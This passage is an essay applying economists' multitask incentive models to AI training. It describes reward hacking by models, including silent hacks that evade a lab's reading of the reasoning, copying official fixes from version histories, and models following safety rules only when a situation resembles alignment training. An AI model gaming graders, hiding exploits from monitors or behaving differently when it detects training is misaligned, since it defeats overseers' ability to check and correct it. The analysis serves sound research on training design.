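The penalty cuts total hacking from 85% to 40%, but almost all the remaining hacks are silent, so the laboratory can no longer find them by reading the reasoning. The penalty lowers the reward for hacking openly but leaves the reward for a silent hack as high as for an honest solution. Silent hacks and honest solutions therefore become more common in the same proportion. On a problem where silent hacks started out more common than honest solutions, they would remain so.

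Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The same caution applies to any held-out measure, because it may stop being an independent check once a laboratory rewards models for doing well on it.

### Grouping tasks by how easy they are to measure

If a bonus for one task harms another, an employer can give the tasks to different people. Holmström and Milgrom analyse two identical workers who can share out a large number of small tasks. Each worker's effort cost depends only on total hours, and the employer can measure some tasks more accurately than others.

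Holmström and Milgrom first show that only one person should be responsible for each task. Paying someone for a noisy result exposes them to risk, and paying two people for the same result exposes both. The best arrangement then gives one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other worker the hardest, even though the two start out identical. The worker with the easily measured tasks gets stronger incentives and works harder.

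The house-remodelling example shows why. Suppose each of two contractors would work eight hours without a bonus and ten with one. If both do a mixture of careful and measurable work, a bonus for speed will pull all their hours away from the careful work, so the homeowner pays flat wages and gets 16 hours. If one contractor does only the measurable work, the homeowner can offer that person the bonus and get ten hours, while the other does eight hours of careful work for a flat wage, for a total of 18.

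Holmström and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to divide work. A factory can't make one worker responsible for output and another for quality if both depend on how fast the same person works. The model also leaves out tasks that make each other easier, which are a reason to assign them to the same worker.

### Restricting the alternatives

Employers also influence effort by forbidding competing activities. In Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 model, a worker has a main job and some private projects, and the employer can ban a project but can't limit the hours spent on it. For example, they note that an office can enforce a ban on personal phone calls more easily than a rule limiting calls to 2% of the day.

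Suppose an hour in the main job is worth 10 to the employer, and t hours on a private project are worth 12t − t² to the worker. The worker continues the project until another hour on it would earn less than the main job pays. If the main job pays 2 an hour, the worker spends five hours on the project and gets an average of 7 an hour from it. Those hours would be worth more in the main job, so the employer should ban the project. If the main job pays 9 an hour, the worker spends only an hour and a half on the project and gets an average of 10.5 an hour, so the employer should allow it.

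Employers should therefore give more freedom to workers with strong incentives and set more rules for workers whose performance is hard to measure. Holmström and Milgrom use this to explain why a salesperson on commission can run errands during the day but a bureaucrat can't. They also show that an employer may ban an activity that is more valuable per hour than one it permits, if people would be tempted to spend too long on it.

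Training environments have the same kind of rule. The researchers who deleted version histories from their coding tasks stopped models from reading them, which had become a way to copy the official fix. A project's history also has honest uses, such as finding the change that introduced a bug. Removing the history is probably right when the grader is weak, because copying then earns a high reward. A laboratory whose grader can recognise copied fixes could leave the history in and let the model learn to use it properly.

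A restriction has an advantage over a penalty because it doesn't depend on a monitor catching the exploit. If the environment makes an exploit impossible, training can't reinforce it. But the laboratory has to think of the exploit first, and the restriction may not exist where customers use the model. For example, a model that never had access to a version history in training hasn't learned to avoid copying a fix from one.

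### Separate models and separate phases

Training two models is the closest equivalent to hiring two workers. A laboratory can copy a pretrained model, train one copy hard on coding tests, and train the other more gently on reviewing or explaining code. Gradient updates to one copy don't change the other's parameters, so training on the coding tests can't damage the second copy's ability to review or explain code.

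Training separate models prevents good side effects as well as bad ones. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, Qwen gained more in competition mathematics when its training also included coding problems. Two specialised models would each miss such gains, and the laboratory would also have to decide which model should answer each request.

Some qualities are hard to separate because they belong to the same piece of work, like speed and care in a factory. A patch, for example, has to pass the tests and be readable. One model could write the patch and a second could make it more readable, with the tests run again afterwards. But if the laboratory trained the second model only on whether the final patch passed, both models would have the same incentive, and readability would again go unrewarded.

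A laboratory may not need a full second model. Small add-ons can reproduce much of the accuracy gain from reinforcement learning, so the laboratory could leave the original parameters unchanged and keep a separate add-on for each kind of task. Switching an add-on off would restore the original model exactly, so a coding add-on would not affect requests that didn't use it. While it was on, it could affect everything the model wrote, so it could still make the explanations in a coding answer worse.

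Separate training phases offer much less protection. Each phase changes the same parameters, so following an intense phase with a gentle one isn't equivalent to dividing the tasks between two workers. Ding and colleagues' model lost its maths gains during later training on other subjects, and a short return to maths restored most of them. A laboratory should therefore revisit earlier skills or mix the tasks throughout training.

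Training in separate phases can also fail when a model learns to tell the phases apart. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that a model that can distinguish alignment training from task training may learn to follow safety rules only in situations that resemble alignment training. Too little would then transfer between phases through the shared parameters, whereas in the maths example later training interfered with an earlier skill. A laboratory can check for this by testing the same rule in both settings, for instance by asking a model whether it may edit a test file and then giving it a coding task in which editing the file would help it pass.
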